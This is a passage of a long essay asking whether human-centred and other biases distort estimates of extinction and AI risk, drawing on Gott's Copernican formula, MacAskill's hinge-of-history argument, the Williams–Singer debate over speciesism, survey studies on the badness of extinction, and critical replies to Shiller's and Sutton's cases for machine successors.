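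Evolutionary theory eventually gave a reason to think he was right. If a species results from a long series of small changes, each building on earlier ones, the whole series would have to happen again for the species to re-evolve. The Belgian palaeontologist Louis Dollo proposed as a law that organisms never return exactly to a former state, even in the conditions in which their ancestors thrived. On this account, humans would not re-evolve after dying out, however suitable the earth remained.

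Moynihan finds that belief in the inevitable return of humanlike beings was still strong in 1918, nearly sixty years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Biologists began to insist in the 1960s that such beings would not necessarily evolve on other planets.

### Objections to this history

Salon's account gives more weight to religion. Christians believed that each person is immortal, so humanity must be too, and that God's plan for the world could not proceed without people. Human extinction became widely conceivable only in the nineteenth century, when educated people became less religious. Physicists also discovered the second law of thermodynamics in the 1850s, which implied that the sun would burn out and leave the earth frozen.

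*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) lists four reasons why the idea of human extinction came so late. Until Cuvier's work, scientists mostly denied that any species could die out. People also believed that a fundamental gap separated humans from nature, and religion dominated thinking about humanity's fate. Finally, until the second half of the twentieth century, the second law of thermodynamics was the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone. Only the belief in a gap is clearly human exceptionalism, though the Christian view also gave humans a special role. The lack of other known means of extinction is not a bias, because a person who had never heard of an asteroid impact or a hydrogen bomb could reasonably feel safe.

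Lucretius shows that people could believe in humanity's permanence without religious reasons, since he denied that gods govern nature. But he is also an imperfect example of belief in plenitude, because he later describes kinds of animals that lacked the cunning, courage or speed to survive and were of no use to people. Predators hunted them until nature reduced them "to utter death", which sounds like permanent extinction, at least on this earth.

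The Stoic philosopher Seneca is another difficult case. He forecast that a single day will bury the human race, a passage Amit Shilo discusses, but the Stoics generally expected the cosmos to be reborn after its destruction. *It's Not the End of the World* (Star, 2023) examines a letter in which Seneca compares a wise man alone in exile to the god Jupiter, waiting between the burning of the world and its rebirth. A review of Star's book in The New York Review of Books suggests that Lucretius and Seneca treated the end of the world as an idea to play with rather than a doctrine. If so, their writings are weak evidence of what Romans seriously expected.

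These passages fit the claim that ancient writers could imagine the end of humanity but seldom described it as final, which is narrower than Moynihan's claim. Even this narrower claim rests on the surviving works of a few educated men.

Harper (2021) objects in *Elites Against Extinction* that Moynihan's book *X-Risk* presents the discovery of extinction as a triumph of Enlightenment reason and omits eugenics, the movement to control human breeding. The word does not appear in the book's 424 pages, although many British writers who worried about humanity's survival in the 1920s and 1930s were eugenicists. Harper says that Darwin made extinction an ordinary event. Many of Darwin's successors accepted that humans could die out like other animals, but still thought humans uniquely privileged because only they could foresee and prevent their own extinction.

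Harper's criticism does not refute the argument about plenitude, but it undermines any suggestion that people stopped thinking in human-centred ways once they accepted that humanity could end. The eugenicists' fears also owed much to their high opinion of their own social class, which made the danger look larger. In 1928 the doctor Charles John Bond speculated that raising the birth rate of the elite might decide whether the race survived.

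### Believing that one's own time is special

Critics of AI risk arguments sometimes suspect that these arguments exaggerate the importance of the present. In 1974 the sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word "chronocentrism" for the belief that one's own times are far more important than any other. A chronocentric forecaster might overestimate the probability of a catastrophe this century simply because it is the century they live in.

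The usual remedy is the Copernican principle, which treats our place and time as ordinary until evidence shows otherwise. The astrophysicist Gott (1993) explained why the principle works in astronomy. By definition there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is likely to be in an ordinary one. He proposed that the same is true of moments in time.

Evidence sometimes shows that humanity's position is unusual. The earth, for example, is not a typical place, because most of the universe is almost empty space. Astronomers learned this by observation, and people don't consider the claim vain. Evidence could likewise show that a particular century is unusual.

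### Gott's formula

Gott had the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. He supposed that his visit came at a random point in the wall's existence, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half. If a quarter of the wall's history had passed, the rest would last three times as long as the first eight years, or 24 years. If three quarters had passed, the rest would last a third as long, or two years and eight months. He therefore gave a 50% chance that the wall would last at least another two years and eight months but no more than another 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

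For 95% confidence, Gott used the middle 95% of a thing's existence, which leaves out the first fortieth and the last fortieth. If only a fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If only a fortieth remains, it is one thirty-ninth as long. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the calculation is:

200,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 5,100 years

200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years

Gott concluded that there is a 95% chance that humanity has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the paper that introduced the method, he expressed this as a total lifespan of between 0.2 and 8 million years. More generally, the probability that something will last at least Y times as long as it already has is:

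P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1 / (1 + Y)

The physicist Carlton Caves showed that Gott's formula requires more than a thing's age, which seems to be its only input. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the example of a woman on her 50th birthday. The formula gives her a one in two chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. We would reject these odds because we know how long people live.

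Caves also imagines a prisoner in a room that will fill with poison gas 30 minutes after someone starts a timer. The prisoner wakes to find that the timer has run for 20 minutes. The formula gives a two-in-three chance of at least 10 more minutes, but the prisoner knows that exactly 10 remain.

The argument uses the age incorrectly. If a large number of things are each observed at a random moment of their existence, half of them will have more time ahead of them than behind them. This is true before anyone learns how old a particular thing is. Once we know its age, the odds depend on how long things of that kind usually last, which we cannot learn from the Copernican principle. Gott's formula gives the right answer only if we start with a particular set of probabilities for the total duration, T, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior. This prior is proportional to 1/T, so it makes a lifespan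 between 10 and 100 years as likely as one between 10,000 and 100,000 years. In a second paper, Caves (2008) concludes that the formula is suitable only for something with no identifiable time scale.

Gott reports in *Space Longevity* that the formula gave correct 95% ranges for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one case still undecided. This is an impressive result for a mixed group of leaders, but it does not show that the formula is the best guide to any one of them. Someone who knew that a leader was 90 and seriously ill could easily make a better forecast.

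In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) raise further objections, including that Gott assumes without justification that humanity will not last for ever. Few people who estimate technological risk would dispute that assumption, but it means the argument includes a claim about the future as well as a modest claim about ourselves.

A forecaster who wants to use the formula must also decide what to count. One could count human births instead of years, which leads to what philosophers call the Doomsday argument. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) puts the number of humans born so far at about 50 billion, though it depends on which prehistoric populations count as human. If births continue at roughly 130 million a year, the two ways of counting give very different results:

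| What one counts | Past total | 95% range for the time left | Chance that humanity ends within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 0.05% |
| Human births | 50 billion | About 10 to 15,000 years | About 21% |

The last column comes from the formula. A century is 0.0005 times the species' age, so the chance that the species ends within a century is 1 − 1/1.0005, or about 0.05%. A century's 13 billion births are 0.26 times the past total, which gives 1 − 1/1.26, or about 21%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, which is about twenty times the figure based on years and a twentieth of the figure based on births. Anyone who cites the Copernican principle to show that such an estimate is too high or too low has to justify choosing years over births, or births over years.

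In a popular article, Gott wrote that the principle forced him to see extinction as "a very real possibility", and he urged people to colonise space soon. The philosopher Bradley Monton agreed that people should colonise space. Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007) reports his argument that technology has not existed for long, which "in the absence of evidence" suggests that it will not last long either. But he warned against fatalism, since people can improve the odds.

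### Whether ours is the most influential time

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely in the next few centuries. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) notes that Parfit gave little argument for this and describes two outlooks that might support it. The first is that new weapons have made extinction unusually likely until people either settle other planets or become wise enough to handle the weapons. The second, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that someone will soon invent a technology, most likely AI that surpasses human intelligence, that lets people alive at the time make their values permanent.

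To make the claim precise, MacAskill defines a time's influentialness as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it for later. This depends on what people know. If a hunter-gatherer's choice could have altered all of human history, but the hunter-gatherer had no way of knowing it, that time was pivotal without being influential in MacAskill's sense.

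MacAskill argues that ours is probably not the most influential time, for two reasons:

1. We should reason as if we were a random sample of all the people who will ever live. If civilisation lasts a million years, it will contain 10,000 centuries, and before looking at any evidence we should give each an equal chance of being the most influential. Ours gets one in 10,000.
2. People's influence has tended to grow through history, partly because they have come to know more. If that continues, later generations will be more influential than we are.

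Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. A particular lottery ticket has a one-in-millions chance of winning, but a printed list of winning numbers is enough to convince the ticket's holder that it has won. For this century to have an even chance of being the most influential, though, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill thinks there are strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but not strong enough to meet that threshold. In an earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he observed that people who care most about the long-run future generally gave this century a probability above 10% of being the most influential.

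In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that the definition of influence is ambiguous and that neither argument should convince anyone. The first is weak partly because we know we are not at a random point in the history MacAskill describes. If civilisation lasts a million years, we are near its beginning, and early people can affect everyone who comes after them.

*Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* mentions several replies of this kind. Extinction or a permanent fixing of values would also reduce the number of later people who could be influential. Suppose each century carries a 1% chance of such an event, and the century in which it happens is the most influential. If it hasn't happened yet, this century has a 1% chance of being the most influential, however long civilisation might otherwise have lasted. This is a hundred times the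 figure of one in 10,000, though the claim is still improbable. The 1% is invented, and a forecaster would need evidence about technology to replace it.

Another reply is that we live in an unusual period because economic growth is much faster now than in most of history and can't continue at this rate. At 2% annual growth, the economy would be about 10^86 times its present size after 10,000 years, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. According to the same summary, MacAskill has some sympathy for this argument but thinks it shows only that the most influential time may come within the next few thousand years. If that period lasts 5,000 years, the most influential century could be any of 50. He also suggests that fast growth might make people who care about the distant future less influential, because rapid change makes it harder to plan.

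MacAskill's conclusion is about influence, so even if it is right, it gives little reason to lower an estimate of AI risk. He points out that the risk of extinction could be high now and higher later, in which case the later period might matter more. The risk could also be high but impossible to reduce, so that people alive today would have little influence over it. Someone could therefore agree that this is probably not the most influential century and still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. His argument does count against a high estimate that depends on assuming this century must be decisive.

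### The wish for cosmic significance

Some people may believe in AI risk because it would make their own work important. In a forum essay, a mathematician and computer scientist who had considered working on AI safety described losing confidence in the risk after noticing such a motive. According to the essay, people with these skills could already have wealth, enjoyable work, respect and power, so only cosmic significance was left to want. If AI threatened all life, the author's work might determine whether the universe was lifeless or filled with happiness. The essay calls this "fertile ground for motivated reasoning".

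The author identified two other sources of error, language and the way people write numbers. "Self-driving car" suggests a trustworthy driver with good intentions, while "pre-driven car" suggests a machine that follows rules its manufacturer wrote. The author found no argument for AI risk that remained convincing after this kind of rewording. With numbers, people readily use enormous powers of ten to describe the possible value of the future, but it feels absurd to write a probability with thirty zeros after the decimal point. They may therefore give tiny risks too high a probability, which makes preventing them look immensely valuable.

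The essay candidly describes how one person came to hold a belief, and others plausibly have the same motive. It can't show how common the motive is or how much it raises estimates. It also leaves to separate posts the direct arguments about AI, which would decide whether the original belief was false. Its advice about language fits the video recommendations it discusses better than it fits today's agents, which can pursue a task for hours without instructions.

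If the wish to feel significant strongly raised estimates of AI risk, people who work on AI safety would give higher estimates than equally knowledgeable people who don't, but they would also do so if they chose the work because they already thought the risk was high. A better test would follow students before and after they chose their careers, to see whether their estimates rose once their own importance depended on the danger. The wish to feel important can also bias judgements that don't concern humanity as a species. For example, it may lead a cancer researcher to overestimate the promise of a drug.

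### When only survivors can look back

People often take comfort from humanity's survival so far. Some of that comfort may come from pride, but the evidence is also skewed, because nobody would be here to study humanity's history if it had died out. Everyone who looks back will therefore find that their species has survived, whether the danger was large or small. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

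Suppose there are 1,000 planets on which civilisation has a 1% chance of dying out each century, and 1,000 on which it has a 10% chance. After ten centuries, about 904 of the safer civilisations and 349 of the others will remain. People in all the surviving civilisations see the same record of ten centuries without extinction.

How much they should learn from that record is disputed. Someone who reasons as if their planet were randomly chosen from the survivors will conclude that it has a 72% chance (904 out of 1,253) of being one of the safer ones. Someone else might argue that any observer was bound to see a record of survival, so the record is no evidence and the chance remains 50%. Neither view requires believing that humans are special. The same problem would arise for rats if they kept historical records, and it arises for thermometers that break in extreme heat, because the ones that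 still work will never have recorded it.

Humility does not correct a selection effect, so researchers need evidence that does not depend on human survival, such as craters on the Moon or the rate at which other species have died out. The effect matters less for AI, because no earlier century contained machines that might outthink people. Humanity's long survival would be a poor guide to that danger even without the selection effect.

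## Whether putting humans first is a bias or a value

Two people can agree on the probability that machines will replace humanity and still disagree about the risk, because they disagree about the severity term in the risk formula. One thinks the loss would be immense, while the other thinks the replacement might be an improvement. Some philosophers argue that nearly everyone overrates the human species, and people who do may also overrate the severity of losing it. Others reply that caring most about humans is no more an error than caring most about one's own children.

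### Williams's defence of the human prejudice

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams defends putting humans first. He begins by rejecting the idea that humanity has a rank in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers mostly thought the rank was high, while many people today, impressed by the size of the universe, think it is very low. Williams thinks both views wrongly assume that the universe has a point of view from which things matter. If it has none, there is no test of cosmic importance for human life to fail.

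Human beings still matter from their own point of view. Someone who puts humans first may therefore mean only that humans are "more important to us", not that they are more important than other animals in any absolute sense. Williams finds the first claim hardly surprising.

Critics then ask for a reason to favour humans, since racists and sexists also favour "one of us". Williams replies that racists and sexists who had to justify themselves rarely stopped at "he's black" or "she's a woman". They added claims about intelligence or character, which were false and helped to keep them in power. He argues that "it's a human being" needs no such claims. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking anything more about them. Williams admits that, despite this difference, the preference for humans could still be a prejudice.

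Peter Singer, the best-known opponent of speciesism, thinks the seriousness of killing a creature depends on capacities such as self-awareness and rationality, whatever its species. Williams asks why these capacities should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value that. If they count because it is better for the universe to contain rational beings, the critics of speciesism have brought back the cosmic point of view. Williams accused these critics of a human-centred error of their own. He described their view, in a statement quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, as an attempt to "project human attitudes onto the universe".

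Singer, a utilitarian, answers that suffering matters whoever suffers. Utilitarians often imagine an ideal observer who knows of all the suffering in the world and takes all of it equally seriously. Williams objects that anyone who really took on that much suffering, even for a few seconds, would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. He thinks people should care about animals, but as an extension of human sympathy, and he accepts that opponents of speciesism are often right about particular ways people treat animals.

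Williams ends the essay by imagining visitors from space. If they attack, defending ourselves raises no hard ethical question. But suppose they are kind, fair-minded and much better than we are at running peaceful societies, and they decide to remove some of our cultural peculiarities, painlessly, because these cause instability. Or suppose they conclude that nothing will improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. People who recognise only impartial principles might have to agree with the visitors, and they could not be sure that any reluctance they felt was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

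### Singer, Savulescu and the replies

The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu argued that the difference between racism and prejudice in favour of humans is accidental. A racist could treat race as a reason in itself, with no theory about intelligence, and would be just as wrong. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't fully answer Savulescu, because "he's one of us" can be a terrible reason, and the fact that people readily accept it for humans does not show that they should.

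Savulescu also called species membership arbitrary, since it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagined discovering that half of all people are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, so he concluded that species cannot be what we care about. Grau answers that the concept of a "human being" used in moral thought is an everyday one, older than genetics, and that it would include our silicon neighbours. This answers the example, but if silicon people can be human in the everyday sense, some future machines might be too, and loyalty to humanity would no longer be a reason to keep them from taking our place.

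Singer and Savulescu objected that Williams's ideal observer counts only suffering. Singer thought that if the observer also counted happiness, only an extreme pessimist would expect it to want the planet destroyed. Grau replies that anyone who felt all the world's pain would be too tormented for its pleasures to console them. He compares Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would refuse to create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. Singer's position seems stronger, because the observer is a device for weighing good against bad, and a person's breakdown under the strain would not show which was greater.

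Singer accepted the conclusion about the aliens that Williams found absurd. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and far-sighted judge could find no alternative to removing our species. But he held that if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should reject the tribal instinct and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu suggested that self-interest might justify resisting even where morality did not. Grau objected that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether impartial morality could justify resistance.

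The American philosopher Cora Diamond thinks that critics such as Singer and Jeff McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay. In *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018), she connects it with his wider criticism of moral theories. Grau also uses an example from Diamond's earlier work, that we do not eat our dead. A corpse cannot think or feel, so the capacities on Singer's list do not easily explain our respect for it. McMahan responded to such cases by asking whether the practice counts against the theory or the theory against the practice. Grau doubts that argument will ever fully settle this, because one side trusts moral theory to correct our attitudes and the other does not.

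Even if Williams is right, his defence does not establish how much extra weight a forecaster should give humans. Grau says he does not try to decide when being human should count, or how much.

### Kahane on cosmic significance

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane argues that Williams dismissed the question of cosmic importance too quickly. Kahane separates value from significance. How good or bad something is can depend on the thing alone, so a pain is as bad in a vast universe as in a small one. Significance is how much attention something deserves given everything else of value in view. The same stain on your suit may deserve some attention on an ordinary day and none if you have just witnessed a terrible tragedy. A thing's cosmic significance is how much attention it deserves when we take everything into account.

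The size of the universe then matters much less than what it contains. Nearly everyone agrees that the suffering and happiness of thinking beings matter, and few people think that lifeless gas and rock matter in themselves. Nobody has found evidence of life beyond Earth. If no such life exists, everything of value in the universe may be on Earth, and humans would be the most significant part of it if, as most people believe, human intelligence makes human lives especially valuable. Kahane concludes that humanity would then have immense cosmic significance, but far less if the universe is full of civilisations.

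Williams said that there is no point of view except ours in which our activities can matter. Kahane thinks this confuses the question of where values come from with the question of how much of the world we consider when we apply them. Someone who thinks that all value comes from human attitudes can still ask how humanity compares with everything else there is, just as someone who thinks that mathematics is a human creation can still calculate the age of the universe.

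Kahane seems right about that, but he has not refuted Williams's main claim that it is permissible for people to be partial to humans. Kahane says that from an impartial standpoint, the existence of beings like us matters greatly, but whether those beings are human matters less. Williams could answer that their being human matters to us. Both philosophers would probably regret human extinction if it left the universe without minds, but they would be more likely to disagree if happy machines remained.

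The distinction between value and significance affects how severe a risk to humanity should be judged. Suppose astronomers found 999 other civilisations as good as ours. Humanity's share of the universe's value would fall from 100% to 0.1%, but its extinction would still kill as many people and end as long a future. The loss would be less severe only to the extent that being unique had made humanity more valuable, just as a broken antique statue is worth more if no others like it exist. Kahane does think rarity adds value, but the size of the universe alone doesn't show that human extinction would be a small loss. He suspects that people's real fault is taking their own existence too lightly.

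### How bad people think extinction would be

Psychologists have tested something close to Kahane's suspicion. They started from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends humanity's future. He predicted that most people would disagree.

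Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then gave larger groups a version of Parfit's question in which the three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. Those who chose the second and third counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

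Some participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members and go on to a long future. In a fourth, humanity would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived.

The table shows the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The last column is for people who said reducing existential risk was their most important cause. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups. The sample sizes combine all versions.

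| Version | British public (1,251) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

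Parfit predicted the public's view correctly. Each change raised the share of people who agreed with him, although the effect of sterilisation among Americans was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

These percentages leave out everyone who gave a different ranking, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students who saw the original version. If we count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the Oxford figure falls from 37% to 24%, so the students look much more like everyone else. Counted the same way, the British figures are 19% for the original version and 67% for the very good future, so the main result still holds.

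### Too little self-regard?

The majority's answer is easy to understand if they were counting deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and the second kills 1.6 billion more. To find the second difference greater, a person has to think that losing humanity's future is worse than another 4.8 billion deaths. Bostrom estimates, conservatively in his view, that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives. If each of those possible lives counts for even a two-millionth as much as a present one, losing them would be worse than those 4.8 billion deaths.

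But many people think we owe nothing to those who may never exist. When Schubert and colleagues asked the 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral. A person who gives no weight to possible people can consistently reject Parfit's view.

Participants compared two differences within one species and did not say whether losing humans would be worse than losing zebras, so the zebra result does not show that people care more about the survival of zebras than about their own. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people feel strongly for human victims and so focus on the deaths, whereas with zebras they find it easier to think about the species. If so, caring more about humans than about animals makes human extinction look less distinctive, which is the opposite of what critics of speciesism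 might expect.

The reminder is better evidence that people overlook something. It gave participants little information they couldn't have worked out themselves, yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. In a blog post about the results, Schubert (2019) concluded that people's views on the subject may be unstable, partly because most have hardly thought about it. The promise of a very good future is weaker evidence of an oversight because it adds new information, and a sensible person should care more about losing a wonderful future than a mediocre one.

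*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys, two American and one Chinese, in which between 66% and 70% of people thought extinction within a century would be bad and between 6% and 9% thought it would be good. The median estimate of its probability was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Yet the median answer for how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority was 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

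These thresholds look strangely high. A 5% chance of losing 8 billion people over a century amounts to an average of 4 million deaths a year, without counting future generations. But when Americans ranked eight problems, they put extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only transport and car crashes. That ranking could still be sensible if they doubted that money would reduce the danger much. Most thought society could do something about it, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask in detail how much.

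In a further experiment, some participants first said how likely the destruction of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. It didn't change how they divided resources between extinction and other problems. Answers to that question also varied between experiments. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive scores favour preventing extinction, the control group averaged 0.54 in this experiment and −0.68 in another.

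There is little sign that self-regard leads the public to exaggerate how bad extinction would be. Most people care a great deal about the humans who would die and less about the species or its distant future. Those who change their answer after a reminder had probably neglected something, but the rest may not share Parfit's values.

### The case for machine successors

Some writers think humanity should be willing to make way for something better. Derek Shiller's argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) has five steps:

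1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out ageing, cruelty and other human defects, so these creatures could have much better lives than ours.
3. Where we can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should, even if our choice changes who those future beings are.
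4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could make better use of them.
5. Humanity should therefore arrange its own extinction and leave the planet to them.

Shiller supports the third step with a comparison to climate policy. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for our own gain, even though a different policy would lead to different people being born. If we must not make the future much worse for whoever lives in it, he sees no good reason why we should be free to pass up a chance to make it much better.

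Shiller's proposal would make each human generation smaller than the last, without killing anyone or forbidding anyone to have children. The final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Some people would rather improve humans, but Shiller replies that designing new creatures will probably be easier than improving existing ones. He suggests keeping a small number of people to satisfy those who value diversity. He compares attachment to our species with biases in favour of one's own sex or race.

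The computer scientist Richard Sutton takes a similar attitude for different reasons. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He argued that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they will go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He then asked his listeners to step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees the arrival of designed beings as a great transition, like the formation of stars or the beginning of life. He said we can choose to see such beings as our offspring and be proud of them. *The future of AI*, an abstract for one of his talks, also recommends embracing AI with courage and pride.

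### Answers to the case for successors

Even if Sutton's four-step forecast is right, it does not show that succession would be good. To show that, he needs the universe's point of view, which Williams says does not exist. Kahane would allow Sutton to consider the universe as a whole, but on Kahane's view a transition matters only if it affects something of value. Kahane's example is a supernova, which has no significance, however immense, if it makes no difference to value.

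Patel told Sutton that kinship with our successors would not be enough to reassure him, because Nazis were human too and we would not want to hand power to a future generation of them. He added that a Russian who was tired of the tsar in the 1900s would still have had reason to ask what kind of change was coming. He compared building AI to raising children, whom parents try to make honest without planning their careers. Sutton agreed that people should seek voluntary change but warned against feeling entitled to control the future.

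According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he separately argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. That may be true of systems with interests of their own, but people can owe such systems decent treatment without being obliged to hand over the planet to them.

Shiller's argument is more careful, and its weakest point is probably the first step. He says it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine is conscious. Suppose a world of conscious machines would be three times as good as a world of humans, and a world of unconscious ones would be worth nothing. Replacement then has the higher expected value only if the probability that the machines are conscious is above one in three. Even then, waiting for better evidence would make sense, because nobody could reverse the decision. Shiller warns,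 however, that people who rely on this doubt will have no answer to his argument if science later removes it.

A second reply accepts that the machines would have better lives. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, illustrate this by imagining that we could build a finer Great Pyramid only by destroying the original, which many people would refuse to do. We might keep humanity for the same reason, and also because, as Cohen put it, "they are us".

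Pugh and colleagues wonder whether Cohen's view is only a bias towards the status quo. One test is to reverse the case and ask whether we would replace happy machines already living on Earth with somewhat happier humans. A consistent follower of Cohen would not, so anyone who would is showing a preference for humans, which needs a different defence.

That defence would be partiality. Most of us think a man may save his drowning brother instead of two strangers, but not that he may save one stranger instead of two because the one is of his own race. Pugh and colleagues point out that anyone who defends partiality for a group has to explain why belonging to it is more like kinship than like race. Williams would say that loyalty to humanity is a moral idea we already use constantly. If he is right, Shiller has also underestimated the harm his proposal would do, since the end of humanity would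 itself be a serious loss to people who care about its future.

Partiality for humans can even support building artificial descendants. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. His argument doesn't rely on the point of view of the universe or require humanity to disappear.

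### Errors about facts and disagreements about values

Some disagreements about severity are about facts: whether machines can feel, whether there is life elsewhere in the universe that can think as we do, or whether the survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. People can be biased about all of these. Someone who dislikes the thought of being replaced may decide for that reason that no machine could be conscious, much as participants in experiments sometimes denied abilities to robots described as perfectly humanlike. But someone who accepts that machines could be conscious and happier than we are, and still wants humanity to continue, has not made a mistake about machines.

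One can test whether a disagreement is about facts or values by fixing the facts in advance. For example, one can ask someone who opposes replacement to suppose that the machines are certainly conscious and happier. If the objection disappears, it was about facts. Schubert and colleagues did something similar in their experiment by promising participants a very good future. Even then, 23% of the British participants who answered thought that the first 80% of deaths made more difference than the loss of that future. If they believed the promise, they probably disagreed with the others about values.

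Putting humans first can be criticised even if it is a value. Singer and Savulescu think that favouring one's own species is a moral mistake, and Savulescu believes that we have reasons to care about some things whether or not we do care about them. If they are right, the preference is an error, though no observation or forecast could show that it is. Defining anthropocentric bias as putting humans first "without good reason" does not settle the question, because people disagree about whether loyalty to one's species is a good reason.

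Values belong only in the severity term of a risk estimate, so two people should be able to agree on how likely happy machine successors are, even if one would regard them as a tragedy and the other would welcome them. Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and something to be proud of. He may be right on both counts, but his pride isn't evidence that it will happen.

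## How much a charge of bias should change a risk estimate, and how to correct for it

People often treat a motive as if it settled a question of fact. For example, they take someone's wish for humans to remain dominant as a reason to think that machines will overtake us.

### Why a comforting belief can still be true

C. S. Lewis found this mistake so common that he named it "Bulverism". In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reproduces, he says that critics should establish that a belief is mistaken before they look for what led the person to it. He gives the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has plenty of money in the bank. The only way to find out whether the man is right is to check his figures. His wish to be rich is relevant only if they contain a mistake, which it may then explain.

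Lewis also thought that Bulverists credit themselves with reasons and their opponents with mere causes, according to a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). But every belief has causes, and having a cause doesn't make a belief false. For example, most people believe that 7 × 8 is 56 because a teacher made them repeat it.

Motives matter more when nobody can check the figures. Suppose a man always reports good news about his money and won't show anyone his accounts. We learn little about his balance from his report, so we should go back to whatever we believed before he spoke. His report isn't evidence that he is poor. Most people who hear an expert's forecast about AI are in this position, because they can't check the reasoning.

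### Charges from both sides

Each side in the dispute over AI risk can explain away the other's view. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests have included many leading researchers. On the pessimistic side, six speakers argued that complacency and denial delay safety work, partly because researchers find the risks unsettling. On the optimistic side, two argued that a century of fiction about robots had taught people to fear a takeover, and others compared the fear to a religion or blamed status anxiety.

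Turing thought that intellectual people would deny that machines could outthink them, because they had the most to lose. The podcast guest, whose argument was about status, thought that the same motive leads men used to being the cleverest person in the room to exaggerate the danger of AI. If one motive can explain both denial and alarm, we can't tell from someone's motive whether their estimate of the risk is too low or too high.

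Similar charges appear in print. Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace today's debates to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes them. On the other side, oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that a well-known essay playing down superintelligence is popular mainly because people, including oliviahelens, would like it to be true. The critic then addresses the essay's claims, as Lewis recommended. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) blames vested interests, mostly financial, for motivated reasoning in the debate. Financial interests could bias claims about risk in either direction, since a company might gain by calling its product safe or by making it sound immensely powerful.

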